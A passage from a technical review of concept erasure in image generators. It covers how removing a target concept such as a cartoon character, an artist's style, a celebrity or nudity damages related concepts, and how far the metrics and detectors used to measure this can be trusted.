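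CLIP may also understate the harm. Amara and colleagues used a vision model to check whether the objects named in the prompts for look-alikes were in the pictures. It found them in 89.0% of checks with the original model, 83.1% after AdvUnlearn, 80.3% after UCE and 67.1% after MACE. UCE lost nearly nine points on this measure, compared with about two on CLIP. In a separate comparison of 50 pairs of pictures, 11 people generally preferred the original model's pictures to those from the UCE-edited models, both for overall quality and for freedom from distortions. Typical faults in the edited models' pictures included misplaced body parts, cropped animals and animals that were too small.

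### Wine glasses and wooden birds

The benchmark built by Saha and colleagues includes a particularly clear case of erasure damaging a sibling concept. They erased "cup" with UCE, MACE, SPM and RECE, an extension of UCE that also searches for other inputs that bring the target back. All four methods reduced the share of pictures in which CLIP recognised a cup from 92% to at most 10%, but they also reduced the share for wine glasses from 91% to between 41% and 47%.

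Over the whole benchmark, damage increased with similarity to the target. Accuracy was lower for concepts close to the target, whether the researchers measured similarity by the cosine similarity of the text vectors or by the number of attributes that would have to change to turn one description into the other.

This supports locality, yet the average loss was large. The original model's accuracy was about 92% across everything it was supposed to preserve, including dozens of objects unlike the target. After editing, accuracy fell to between 53% and 67%, depending on the method. Wei and colleagues used the same 79 everyday objects and the same version of Stable Diffusion, but found far less harm to objects unlike the target. Accuracy on random objects was 93.4% after UCE and 87.8% after ESD.

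The difference is most likely due to the prompts. Wei and colleagues asked for "an image of" an object, whereas 63 of the 64 prompts per object in the other benchmark add a size, a colour or a material, as in "small red wooden car". An edited model might still draw a car but get these details wrong. Some of the erased targets also included attributes, and erasing them could affect objects of a completely different kind. With every method Saha and colleagues tried, a model could no longer draw a blue chair after "blue couch" was erased, or a green handbag after "green broccoli" was erased. A shared word could explain both failures, but not why erasing "large bed" stopped a model from drawing a red clock.

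Attributes can also move from one object to another. The researchers prompted the model for two objects and gave an attribute only to the one they had erased, as in "a wooden bench and a bird". The original model applied the attribute to the wrong object about 35% of the time. After editing, this rose to between 52% and 61%. In the bench example, the bench disappeared and the bird was made of wood. The attention maps showed that the image patches responding to the word "wooden" had shifted from the bench to the bird.

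Saha and colleagues call this attribute leakage and report that it was greatest for size, at 67% to 76% after editing. But the original model already got size wrong 55% of the time. Colour errors increased more, from 20% to between 46% and 50%. When the researchers erased "couch" and asked for a large couch and a donut, large donuts went from 32% of pictures to between 74% and 84%, depending on the method and the judge. This result is doubtful evidence of leakage because a donut alone in a picture will often look large, whether or not the word "large" has moved to it, while the missing object would not explain why a bird looks wooden.

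This kind of leakage affects objects that share a prompt with the erased one, even when the two are as dissimilar as a bird and a bench, so it does not fit the idea of a radius. Tests that prompt for one object at a time cannot detect the harm, because the edited model may draw birds perfectly well on their own.

### Why the same method gets different results

The apparent damage from UCE depends heavily on the test. Scores for look-alikes fell by about two points in EraseBench and from 94.5% to 86.0% in the study by Wei and colleagues. Scores for wine glasses fell by 44 points. On breeds and species, neighbour accuracy after erasure was between 32% and 61%.

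Much of this spread probably reflects how similar the neighbours were to the target. Wei and colleagues' similar pairs include the bicycle and the motorbike, which are easier to tell apart than two spaniels. How completely the target was erased also matters. UCE left the target recognisable in about 42% of pictures for EraseBench's look-alike targets, but in no more than 2% for the breeds and species, so the more damaging edits were also more thorough.

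The damage also depends on which concepts surround the target. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) compared thirteen methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. One of them, STEREO, is designed to stop indirect prompts from bringing the target back. Its edited models kept 32% of the neighbours of "castle", such as palaces and fortresses, but only 2% of the neighbours of "dog". This gap partly reflects intended erasure, because the neighbours of "dog" include puppies and Labradors, which erasing dogs should remove. The losses around "castle" are harder to justify, and the researchers had measured that target as relatively isolated in the model.

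These studies support a limited version of locality. Erasing one concept usually leaves an unrelated object recognisable if the model draws that object well and the prompt is plain. ESD lowered scores by about 7 points for Wei and colleagues' random objects and by about 20 for their similar ones. The pattern is weaker for concepts the model never learned properly, for detailed descriptions, and for crude methods such as Forget-Me-Not, which did widespread harm on Imagenette as well as to closely related concepts. The damage to related concepts ranges from a few points to a total loss.

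### Newer image generators

Almost all of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Saha and colleagues repeated their tests on versions 1.5 and 2.1, and the average accuracy on preserved concepts was within about two points of the original results. This suggests the original results were not due to chance, but it is weaker evidence about newer designs, because both versions are closely related to 1.4.

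Researchers still rely on an old model, Stable Diffusion 1.4. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) mainly uses it "for computational efficiency" and adds a preliminary study of three targets on FLUX, a newer transformer-based generator. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) also edits Stable Diffusion 3, but checks related concepts only on version 1.4 and only for one target, Van Gogh's style.

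The most direct comparison suggests that erasing a concept may damage its neighbours more in newer models. Wang and colleagues used ESD to erase "dog" from three image generators, matching the strength of the erasure as closely as they could. The edited models kept 93.5% of the neighbouring concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 77.1% on SDXL, its larger successor, and 35.6% on FLUX. Unrelated concepts survived on FLUX, so the damage was still local. This result is also hard to interpret because the neighbours include "puppy" and "Labrador", which a model should no longer draw once "dog" has been erased. The figure for Stable Diffusion 1.4 may be high partly because ESD removed the word "dog" but left the model able to draw the animals.

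*FlowErase-RL* (2026), by contrast, suggests that smaller models are more easily damaged. Its method was designed for flow-matching models such as FLUX. When the researchers used it to erase nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older and smaller model, general image quality fell markedly. The two findings are compatible, because general quality scores barely reflect damage to neighbouring concepts. A larger model could keep its overall quality better and still lose more of the concepts close to the target.

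Erasing several objects together can do broader damage on FLUX. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) reports tests that erased three objects at once. With ESD, accuracy on other objects ranged from 47% to 87%, depending on the three. The worst combination was the parachute, the banana and the Siamese cat. Erasing these left accuracy on other objects at 47% with ESD, 24% with Concept Ablation, and 22% with EraseAnything, a method made for this type of model. The paper's own method kept it at 78%. The three targets are not obviously related, so it is hard to call the losses local.

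Autoregressive generators pose a different problem. They build a picture by predicting tokens, small units of image content, much as a language model predicts pieces of text. In the "next-scale" type, the first token represents the whole picture, and the model then predicts finer and finer grids. In *ScaleErasure*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that a single coarse token may encode both a naked body and the beach behind it, so editing that token changes both. Their method therefore skips the two coarsest grids and alters only the tokens most relevant to the target. Without this selection, when the edit acted on all tokens, the FID on everyday captions rose from 2.9 to 73.1, a severe loss of general quality.

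*Closing the Safety Gap* (2025), which introduced an erasure method called S-VARE for autoregressive image generators, reports that methods carried over from diffusion models have not worked well on them. *SACE* (2026) found that neither S-VARE nor *EAR* (2025), a method for the autoregressive model Janus-Pro, preserved harmless content adequately. In *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (2026), fine-tuning the whole model changed how untargeted concepts looked, whereas changing only the parts most involved with the target left the background intact. Each paper presents its own method as an improvement, so its criticisms of rival methods warrant some caution, but the papers agree that editing the whole model easily affects other concepts. ScaleErasure's tests covered nudity and two cartoon characters, Pikachu and SpongeBob, so they don't show how erasing a springer spaniel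 from such a generator would affect other spaniels.

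## What happens to similar characters, artists and faces when one is erased?

Developers are more likely to be asked to remove cartoon characters, artists and real people from a model than spaniels or other ordinary objects, which is why *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* leaves ordinary objects out. Copyright protects characters such as Mickey Mouse. An image model can imitate a living artist's style at almost no cost and apply it to subjects the artist never painted. Celebrities may object to fake pictures of themselves.

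Characters, artists and faces are hard to erase without damaging concepts the developer wants to keep, because they share so many features with them. Snoopy has the bold outlines and flat colours of many other cartoon characters. Claude Monet painted in the same period as Camille Pissarro and used a similar palette. Bill Clinton's face has the same general structure as any other, and he shares a first name with Bill Murray.

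### Two common tests

The smaller of the two usual tests erases one to three concepts and checks a handful of others. In *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026) ran this test on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to evaluate a new method, CARE. They erased Snoopy, alone or together with Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob, and checked the remaining characters plus Pikachu, a dog and a legislator. For artists, they erased Van Gogh, Picasso or Monet and checked the other two plus Andy Warhol and Caravaggio. For celebrities, they erased Bruce Lee, Marilyn Monroe or Melania Trump and checked the other two plus Anne Hathaway and Tom Cruise. Their smaller follow-up runs used 15 prompt templates with ten samples each.

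A low CLIP score for the target shows that it is gone. For the kept concepts, the test uses FID to compare the edited model's pictures of Mickey, for example, with the original model's pictures of Mickey, whereas FID usually compares a model's pictures with everyday photographs. A high FID therefore means that the pictures have changed, though not necessarily for the worse.

In the larger test, from the MACE paper, Lu and colleagues chose 200 celebrities whom a face detector could reliably recognise in the original model's portraits. They erased 1, 5, 10 or 100 of them and measured how often the detector still recognised the 100 they meant to keep. They also split 200 artists the same way and scored the images with CLIP. Researchers still use versions of this test. *Set You Straight* (2025) erases 100 celebrities, and *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) erases 10, with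 "celebrity" as the replacement concept.

### Snoopy and the other cartoons

The table shows the results of six earlier methods when each erased only Snoopy. Upman and colleagues took these figures from *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space* (2024), which introduced the last method, AdaVD, so the comparison may favour AdaVD. Negative prompting gives the model a second prompt to steer away from. The original model's CLIP score for Snoopy was 28.5.

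| Method | Snoopy (CLIP score) | Mickey (FID) | SpongeBob (FID) | Pikachu (FID) | Dog (FID) | Legislator (FID) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Ablation | 25.4 | 38.4 | 41.6 | 29.7 | 27.8 | 27.4 |
| MACE | 20.8 | 118.0 | 111.9 | 82.0 | 43.3 | 66.0 |
| SPM | 23.9 | 33.1 | 34.7 | 23.9 | 19.6 | 18.3 |
| Negative prompting | 23.7 | 59.6 | 78.7 | 52.4 | 67.5 | 55.2 |
| SLD | 27.8 | 48.1 | 55.4 | 38.7 | 42.0 | 49.1 |
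| AdaVD | 20.3 | 5.7 | 8.6 | 5.8 | 2.3 | 6.1 |

All six methods for erasing Snoopy changed SpongeBob more than they changed dogs, so being a cartoon apparently mattered more than being a dog. Negative prompting and SLD changed nearly everything by a similar amount.

The CLIP scores for the kept concepts help to show whether erasure damaged them or only changed them. When MACE erased Snoopy, Snoopy's score fell by 7.7 points. Mickey's fell by 3.6 and SpongeBob's by 4.0, about half as much. Pikachu lost 1.6 points, the legislator 1.5 and the dog 0.3. MACE therefore made the other cartoons harder to recognise as well as different. With Concept Ablation, Mickey's FID was 38, but his CLIP score rose slightly, from 26.5 to 26.8, so the model was drawing different pictures that were still recognisable as Mickey.

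Erasing more characters generally changed the remaining ones further. With SPM, erasing Mickey and SpongeBob as well as Snoopy raised Pikachu's FID from 24 to 40, but the dog's only from 20 to 23. Concept Ablation followed the same pattern. MACE was less regular. Pikachu's FID was 82 with one character erased, 111 with two and 100 with three.

### Artists

EraseBench has the clearest figures on similar artists. Amara and colleagues erased 15 artists one at a time and tested two similar artists for each, such as Cézanne and Émile Bernard for Van Gogh. They also prompted for each erased artist's style without using the name, for example by describing a sunflower field with swirling brushstrokes and vibrant, unblended colours for Van Gogh. The table shows how often CLIP recognised the results.

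| Model | Erased artist, by name | Erased artist, by description | Similar artists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 72.3% | 80.7% | 69.0% |
| After UCE | 21.1% | 52.2% | 61.0% |
| After MACE | 20.2% | 36.7% | 49.2% |
| After ESD | 15.1% | 61.9% | 40.3% |
| After AdvUnlearn | 14.5% | 37.4% | 27.4% |
| After Receler | 8.7% | 45.3% | 22.8% |

Across all five methods, the more thoroughly a method removed the artist's name, the more it lowered scores for similar artists. Several methods also lowered scores much more for artists than for objects. Receler lowered them by 46 points for similar artists and 20 for look-alike objects, and AdvUnlearn lowered them by 42 and 21.

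When Amara and colleagues erased Hieronymus Bosch, the Netherlandish painter of crowded, fantastical scenes, the edited models struggled to reproduce the style of Albrecht Altdorfer, a younger German contemporary. Erasing Degas visibly changed images in the style of Mary Cassatt, and erasing Kandinsky removed the geometric forms from images in the style of Kazimir Malevich under all the methods tested. These examples were chosen as illustrations, so they show what the damage looks like but not how common it is.

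Erasing many artists at once can damage the kept artists as much as the erased ones. When Lu and colleagues used one version of ESD to erase 100 artists, the CLIP score fell from nearly 30 for both groups to 19.7 for the erased artists and 19.6 for the 100 kept ones. UCE preserved the kept artists better, with scores of 21.3 for erased artists and 25.7 for kept ones, but the model's images for everyday captions got worse, with FID rising from 14 to 78.

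Damage from erasing a style also seems to spread more widely than damage from erasing an object. In *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) measured changes in the content and style of pictures for 24 other concepts per target, eight of them near, eight at a middle distance and eight far away. If distance made no difference, each group would account for a third of the total damage. For objects, the near group accounted for 39% and the far group for 29%. For styles, the figures were 35% and 33%, both close to a third. A second measure of style gave similar results. These are shares of the damage, so they don't show whether erasing a style does more harm overall.

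Wei and colleagues likewise found heavy losses among both similar and randomly chosen artists. When SPM erased Van Gogh, the FID was 32 for Monet but around 60 for Warhol and Caravaggio, who painted nothing like Van Gogh. A developer who checks only the erased artist's closest contemporaries would therefore miss much of the damage.

### How well can software judge a style?

All these figures depend on software that can recognise a style, which is harder than recognising an object such as a dog. CLIP recognised similar artists in only 69% of the original model's pictures. In the rest, the image model may have failed to reproduce the style, or CLIP may have failed to recognise it.

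*Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* tested its judges, the question-answering vision models InternVL and Qwen, on sample images from five art movements. On average, InternVL correctly identified the movement in 82.5% of cases and wrongly reported it in 4.7% of pictures that did not belong to it. For Qwen, the figures were 76.1% and 9.9%. The two models differed widely on some movements. InternVL recognised 92.2% of the Expressionist pictures and Qwen 57.5%, while for ukiyo-e, the Japanese woodblock style, InternVL recognised 72.8% and Qwen 95.5%. Telling Expressionism from ukiyo-e is also much easier than telling Monet from Pissarro, who were both Impressionists.

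A judge's verdict can also be right for the wrong reason. One of the benchmark's prompts for Manet's style describes Manet himself sitting at an outdoor café. InternVL classified an edited model's picture as still containing the style, and its explanation listed the man's beard and hat as well as the brushwork.

Some researchers measure how much a picture's style has changed instead of classifying it. Zhang and colleagues used Contrastive Style Descriptors, which turn a picture's style into a vector that depends less on its subject. They also used Gram matrices, which capture texture and brushwork by recording which visual features tend to occur together. These measures can detect that a picture in Pissarro's style has changed, but not whether it still looks like his work.

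### Faces

Faces are easier to score. Lu and colleagues used a detector, made by the image company GIPHY, that identifies celebrities with 98% accuracy.

Erasing one celebrity often changes pictures of other celebrities without making them unrecognisable. After MACE erased Marilyn Monroe, the FIDs for the four other celebrities were between 71 and 76. But the CLIP scores for Bruce Lee and Tom Cruise rose slightly, so their pictures still matched their names. SPM changed the other celebrities' pictures less, with FIDs from 19 to 33.

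*Erasing with Precision* (2025) likewise found that all but one of the methods it tested had minimal impact on other concepts, and that celebrities were not particularly difficult to erase. However, it erased one concept at a time in deliberately simple conditions, where its authors expected high scores. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* also erased one celebrity at a time, but it tested the 100 dictionary words closest to each celebrity in CLIP's representation and found much larger losses. The original model drew 48% of these words recognisably. That fell to 37% after UCE, 24% after MACE and 20% after ESD. For Taylor Swift, the words include "rapper" as well as "Madonna", so the losses are not limited to other famous faces.

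Erasing many celebrities together is riskier. In the MACE paper, UCE's accuracy on kept celebrities fell rapidly once it had erased more than ten. ESD removed the targets, but when prompted for one it often drew something other than a face. Erasing 100 celebrities with MACE reduced accuracy on the kept ones from 93.9% to 84.6%. When Lu and colleagues trained MACE's 100 small modules on all denoising steps equally and merged them by simple averaging, that accuracy was only 32.2%.

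Zhang and colleagues found that erasing a celebrity depends more on a single layer of the network than erasing an artist's style does, which may make faces easier to erase precisely. They put the 16 cross-attention layers of an edited model into the original model one at a time to measure how much each contributed to the erasure. A single layer accounted for 72% of the effect for celebrities, compared with 26% for objects and 21% for artists' styles. They repeated this with more than 70 targets of each kind.

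### Names or looks?

Lu and colleagues single out Bill Murray as hard to preserve when Bill Clinton is among the 100 people erased, though the two men do not look much alike. *Set You Straight* reports the same difficulty with John Lennon when John Wayne is erased. As with Paul Walker and other people called Paul, an edit that disturbs the early denoising steps for one can spoil images of the other. Erasing 100 people creates more of these overlaps. The list of people to erase in *SELECT* (2025) includes three actors called Chris and three women called Jennifer, so any other Chris or Jennifer shares a name with three targets.

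MACE therefore concentrates its training on later steps. Without this, its accuracy on kept celebrities fell from 84.6% to 61.8%. This is good evidence that disturbing the early steps does harm, but weaker evidence about shared names, because the accuracy is an average over all 100 kept people and Lu and colleagues do not separate those who share a name with a target from the rest.

Erasing a concept can also damage others that look similar, even when their names have no word in common. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* erased Pikachu, a yellow cartoon character, and then prompted for a banana. The original model produced one in eight of ten pictures, compared with six after erasure with UCE, four with MACE, two with ESD and one with Receler. MACE also got the banana's colour wrong. Pictures of lemons got worse too. With ten pictures per word, small differences could be chance, but a fall from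 eight to one is hard to attribute to it.

Other cases do not show which of the two explanations is right. Erasing Mickey Mouse with ESD, UCE, MACE or Receler reduced Minnie Mouse from nine pictures in ten to none, but she shares both his surname and the shape of his ears. With UCE, Minions, the yellow film characters, still appeared in eight pictures in ten. After erasing Van Gogh, UCE still produced Manet in eight pictures in ten and Renoir in nine, but Charles Darwin and Virginia Woolf each fell from nine to four, though neither shares a name with Van Gogh. Perhaps the text encoder represents the bare surnames of famous people in similar ways, but the benchmark did not test this.

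A more direct approach is to request the same appearance in different words. *RealEra* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2024) reports that after an earlier method erased Tom Cruise, a request for a still from "Mission Impossible" could produce his face. EraseBench uses descriptions to test the same thing on a larger scale. After Receler, CLIP recognised an erased artist's style in 45% of pictures when the prompt described it, but recognised similar artists, requested by name, in only 23%. ESD and AdvUnlearn showed the same pattern, while MACE and UCE preserved the similar artists better than the described style. The comparison is rough, because CLIP also scored the descriptions higher than the names before any edit. Still, it suggests that an edit can block the names of artists it was not meant to erase while leaving much of the target's style available through descriptions.

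## What does suppressing nudity do to anatomy, art and ordinary pictures of people?

Riccio, Curto and Oliver (2024), in *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared the rules of five image-generator companies, all of which prohibited explicit nudity. Concepts close to nudity include many that people have good reason to ask for, such as bare feet, swimmers, breastfeeding mothers, Botticelli's Venus and people in general.

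Developers suppress nudity in three ways, each of which does a different kind of harm. Filtering nude images out of the training data can leave a model with too few pictures of bodies to learn from. Erasing nudity from a finished model can damage its existing ability to draw people. Blocking prompts or finished pictures leaves that ability intact but withholds harmless pictures along with indecent ones.

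### Stable Diffusion 2 and the missing people

Stability AI filtered adult content out of Stable Diffusion 2.0, which it released in November 2022. According to Fortune (2022), the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, told users that it had to stop people from generating either children or pornography, because a model that allowed both was "a recipe for disaster".

Stability AI loosened the filter within weeks. Its *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) acknowledges that the first filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people, although pictures of buildings, interiors, wildlife and landscapes had improved. For version 2.1, the company trained the 2.0 model further on data from a less aggressive filter, which removed fewer harmless images by mistake. It reported that the new version produced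 better anatomy and hands.

This evidence is unusually direct because the developer itself blamed its filter for worse pictures of people. But the comparison is not controlled, since version 2.0 also had a new text encoder, and version 2.1 had more data and training as well as a looser filter. The release note includes no measurements of anatomy, and Stability AI still warned on the model card for 2.1 that faces and people might not be generated properly.

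The looser filter may also have lost most of the original benefit. On one standard set of risky prompts, version 2.0 had roughly halved the number of images with exposed body parts. When Chen and colleagues tested version 2.1 on four sets of risky prompts, it produced only about 4% fewer nude images than version 1.4 overall, and it produced more on three of the four sets. They used a different detector, so the results are only roughly comparable.

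### Stable Diffusion 3 and the girl on the grass

In June 2024, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, and users quickly noticed that it mangled bodies. PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3 AI Makes Eldritch Body Horror Abominations* reports one user's complaint that they asked for a photograph of a person napping in a living room and got a monster. 404 Media describes a forum full of images of mangled hands and women with upside-down bodies.

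The failures seemed to depend on the pose. In *Girl lying on the grass*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user DIOcheng could not get a normal picture of that scene, although the older SDXL drew it well. Other users found that people facing the camera came out well, but profiles and less common poses did not. Several praised the model's lettering and landscapes. One also found its living rooms worse than SDXL's, so the problems may not have been limited to people.

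Many users blamed the company's efforts to keep nudity out of the model. This is plausible, since a filter that flags reclining bodies as possible nudity would also discard photographs of people sleeping or sunbathing. But the users inferred this from the pictures, without knowing what was in the training data.

Stability AI's own explanation is compatible with theirs but does not confirm it. Its *License Update* attributes the problems mainly to body poses and words that were "too rarely seen in the training set", and does not mention filtering. A strict filter could have made those poses rare, or the collection may have contained few of them to begin with. The distorted bodies are well documented, but it is still conjecture that filtering caused the shortage of examples.

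### A controlled test of filtering

A developer has to train the same model with and without a filter to separate the filter's effect from everything else that changes between releases. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues did this in *No Safe Dose* (2026) with a 1.2-billion-parameter model and about 8 million images. They varied the share of unsafe images, which included violence and weapons as well as nudity, from 0% to 9.6%.

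More unsafe training images led to more unsafe output. On a test in which nine in ten prompts were meant to elicit unsafe pictures, the share of unsafe pictures rose from 16.6% with no unsafe training images to 26.4% with the most. On harmless prompts, the share stayed at about 1%. Sexual content and nudity varied most consistently with the mix of training data, so filtering appears better suited to them than to hate or self-harm, which depend more on context.

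Filtering barely changed general image quality. The FID on everyday captions was 28.1 for the model trained on filtered data and 27.9 for the one trained on unfiltered data, and scores for caption match and human preference also changed little. Many everyday captions describe people, so a general failure to draw them would probably have affected these scores. A weakness with people lying down might not have affected them, and the main results include no test of anatomy or pose.

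The filter also removed very little, since 96,000 of the 7.94 million images in the unfiltered collection were unsafe. Nudity accounted for 28% of those, or about 0.3% of the collection. Stability AI's first filter for version 2.0 evidently removed far more pictures of people. All the images in the main experiment also came from other image generators, including FLUX and Midjourney, which are a cleaner source than the web.

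A stricter version of the filter shows more clearly how harmless pictures can get lost. Friedrich and colleagues admitted an image only if four safety classifiers all judged it safe. This removed another 14.7% of the images that the first classifier had passed, more than a million pictures. A majority of the other three classifiers objected to only 1.0% of the images the first had passed, so about 93% of the discarded pictures were rejected by a single classifier. The stricter filter reduced unsafe output only from 16.6% to 13.6%. If many of the discarded images show people in bed or on beaches, the result could be the shortage of poses that Stability AI described.

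### Does erasure spare feet and bellies?

When a developer erases nudity from a finished model, the nearest neighbours are the parts of the body that are not indecent. Chen and colleagues tested how well 13 methods spared them in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used NudeNet, a program that finds and labels exposed body parts in pictures, and calculated the erasure proportion (EP), the share of detections that disappeared after the edit:

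$$\text{EP} = \frac{N_{\text{original}} - N_{\text{edited}}}{N_{\text{original}}}$$

They did this separately for two groups of body parts. The "genital" group includes breasts and buttocks as well as genitals, and the other group includes feet, armpits and bellies. The difference between the two proportions is the genital ratio difference (GRD):

$$\text{GRD} = \text{EP}_{\text{genital}} - \text{EP}_{\text{other}}$$

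A high value means that the method concentrated on the parts it was supposed to remove. A negative value means that it removed proportionally more feet and bellies than breasts and genitals. The table also gives the share of nude images that each method eliminated in a separate test with prompts designed to bring nudity back. SLD appears at three strengths. ESD appears in two versions, ESD-x, which retrains the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u, which retrains the other layers. SelfD learns a safe direction inside the model from harmless images.

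| Method | Genital ratio difference (percentage points) | Nude images eliminated, hostile prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SLD-Medium | 12.0 | 3% |
| ESD-x | 10.3 | 11% |
| AdvUnlearn | 10.1 | 92% |
| Concept Ablation | 8.1 | 4% |
| SPM | 6.2 | 1% |
| SLD-Strong | 6.0 | 51% |
| SelfD | 5.4 | 10% |
| Negative prompting | 5.3 | 6% |
| SLD-Max | 3.8 | 94% |
| MACE | 3.5 | 92% |
| UCE | 3.4 | 49% |
| ESD-u | −0.3 | 44% |
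| SalUn | −6.4 | 74% |

Chen and colleagues argue that SalUn did poorly because its unsafe training images lead it to associate the entire body with nudity. Methods that use safe images instead change what the word "nudity" means to the model, without affecting the rest of the body. This explanation is reasonable, but the benchmark did not test it by changing SalUn's training images. MACE also learns from unsafe pictures and still scored 3.5, perhaps because it uses masks to confine the edit to the relevant part of each picture.

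A similar explanation fits the two versions of ESD. ESD-u changes layers that affect how things look regardless of the prompt, and bare skin looks much the same on a belly as on a breast. ESD-u was less selective than ESD-x but more thorough. On the 4,703 risky prompts, it eliminated 64% to 72% of nude images, compared with 42% to 48% for ESD-x.

GRD is a difference between two proportions, so it does not show how large either of them is. Suppose that an unedited model produces 1,000 exposed body parts in each group. One edited model still produces 880 from the genital group and all 1,000 from the other, so it has removed 12% and 0%. A second produces 20 and 140, so it has removed 98% and 86%. Both have a GRD of 12, but the first has removed little nudity, while the second has removed nearly all of the genital group and also most feet and bellies.

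SPM is an example of the first possibility. Its GRD of 6.2 is respectable, but it eliminated at most 13% of nude images on any of the four sets of ordinary risky prompts. SLD-Max is probably closer to the second. It eliminated at least 92% of nude images on each set, but its GRD of 3.8 implies that feet and bellies disappeared almost as completely as the parts it targeted.

A model that draws far fewer feet after editing may still be able to draw them. If a prompt asks for a nude person and the edited model draws someone in a coat and boots, the clothes cover the feet and belly. To test whether the model can still draw feet, researchers have to prompt it for bare feet in a harmless setting.

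One way to protect such parts is to preserve a related concept during erasure, but the choice of concept matters. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024) found that "nudity" correlated most strongly with the female breast, while "person" and "body" correlated more strongly with feet. Preserving "person" might therefore protect feet but do little to protect breasts, including those in medical or artistic pictures.

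### Can the edited model still draw a person?

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, tested for a more basic loss, the ability to generate a recognisable person. They erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 using nine earlier methods, then prompted the resulting models for a picture of a person. A picture passed if CLIP matched it more closely to "person" than to any of 80 other labels. The share of pictures that passed is called the CARE score, which is unrelated to the erasure method called CARE.

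The unedited model scored 97%. SPM, MACE and Forget-Me-Not scored 95% or 96%, ESD 89% and UCE 83%, but AdvUnlearn scored only 36% and STEREO 11%. Their defences against attempts to bring nudity back apparently suppressed people as well. FID on everyday captions showed little of this damage, rising from 14.1 to 15.5 for AdvUnlearn and to 17.8 for STEREO.

AdvUnlearn's result raises particular doubts about the genital ratio difference, a measure on which it ranked third of 13. The two studies used different prompts and may have used different training settings, but a method can still appear selective about body parts while often failing to draw a person at all.

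Human reviewers counted the people in the same kind of pictures, and their counts agreed closely with the CARE score across all the targets in the study. The exception was STEREO, whose pictures contained more people than the score suggested, but the figures were so degraded that CLIP often failed to recognise them.

Smaller differences in the scores are less dependable. UCE scores 83% in one of the paper's tables and 91% in another. When Kim and colleagues replaced CLIP with a similar model, SigLIP, they listed AdvUnlearn's score as 80%, far above the unedited model's 47%, but still described AdvUnlearn as the weakest. The 80% may be a misprint. If it isn't, AdvUnlearn's result depends heavily on which model does the scoring, and the human counts are the better evidence.

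Nudity is also hard to suppress in video generators without making people in general look worse, according to *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026), because it is "deeply entangled with human structure."

### What nudity detectors get wrong

Most of the evidence on nudity depends on automatic detectors, which sometimes miss nudity and sometimes flag pictures that contain none. Chen and colleagues compared NudeNet with the judgement of three human experts and found that it classified 81.8% of their pictures correctly. Only 16% of the pictures contained nudity, so a detector that labelled every picture as free of nudity would have been correct more often, on 84% of them.

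*Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space* reports that NudeNet can mistake a circle with a dot in it for an exposed breast, and an open mouth for male genitals.

In *VisualErase*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such errors can matter. They erased nudity with their own method, then attacked the edited model with prompts designed to recover it. NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 cases, an apparent success rate of about 31%. A stricter evaluator, which required recognisable explicit anatomy, found none. The pictures NudeNet flagged included male torsos, clothed people, suits of armour, puppets and blurred shapes.

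The count of zero needs some caution, because Xiang and colleagues designed both the erasure method and the evaluator used to test it. They had tuned the evaluator to avoid false alarms, and in calibration it missed 4 of 19 pictures that contained explicit anatomy, so it could have missed a few here too. Even so, most of the 36 were probably not real failures, and a developer who relied on NudeNet might make the edit much stronger than necessary and damage ordinary pictures of people.

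The choice of which body parts a detector counts as nudity also distorts results. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) counts exposed feet, armpits, bellies and male chests, so an edited model scores better if it stops drawing bare feet. Chen and colleagues count the loss of feet, armpits and bellies as a side effect. A picture of a barefoot gardener could therefore lower a method's score in the first study and raise it in the second.

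Papers also differ in how confident a detector must be before it reports a body part. *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space* sets the threshold at 0.3, *VisualErase* at 0.45 in its comparison, and *Beyond Text Prompts* at 0.6. A lower threshold catches more real nudity but also flags more armour and puppets, so totals from different papers are a poor basis for comparing methods.

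### Painted and sculpted nudes

A painted nude is literally nudity, but it is also a neighbour of pornography that many developers would want to keep. Research on erasure mostly treats it as part of the target. One prompt in *SACE* asks for a classical oil painting of a nude woman on a velvet sofa, to test whether the method suppresses the nudity. In *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026), an automatic evaluator decides that a white marble-like statue violates its nudity policy because the breasts and buttocks are visible. By these standards, a method that removed pornography but kept nudes in art would score worse than one that removed both.

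Classifiers that developers use to screen images also mistake artistic nudes for pornography. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) reports false positive rates of 21.5% to 47.9%, depending on the classifier. If a developer filtered a training collection with classifiers like these and the rates carried over, the collection would lose between a fifth and a half of its artistic nudes. The model would then have fewer examples of how painters and sculptors depict the body.

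Commercial services also filter prompts and finished pictures. Riccio and colleagues tried 161 prompts about people on each of five models: three from Stability AI, DALL-E 3 (through a Microsoft service) and Midjourney. The services blocked or restricted 24% of the 805 attempts.

Thirty of the prompts concerned artistic nudity. All five models rejected every prompt that contained the word "nude" or a variant of it, including requests for a new version of Modigliani's *Reclining Nude* and a picture of museum visitors looking at a nude sculpture. The Stability AI models and Midjourney sometimes produced nudes when the prompt avoided the word, such as when it requested a new version of Botticelli's *Birth of Venus* or Michelangelo's *David*, so the prompt filter was probably reacting to particular words. DALL-E 3 was stricter and restricted 83% of the artistic nudity prompts in some way.

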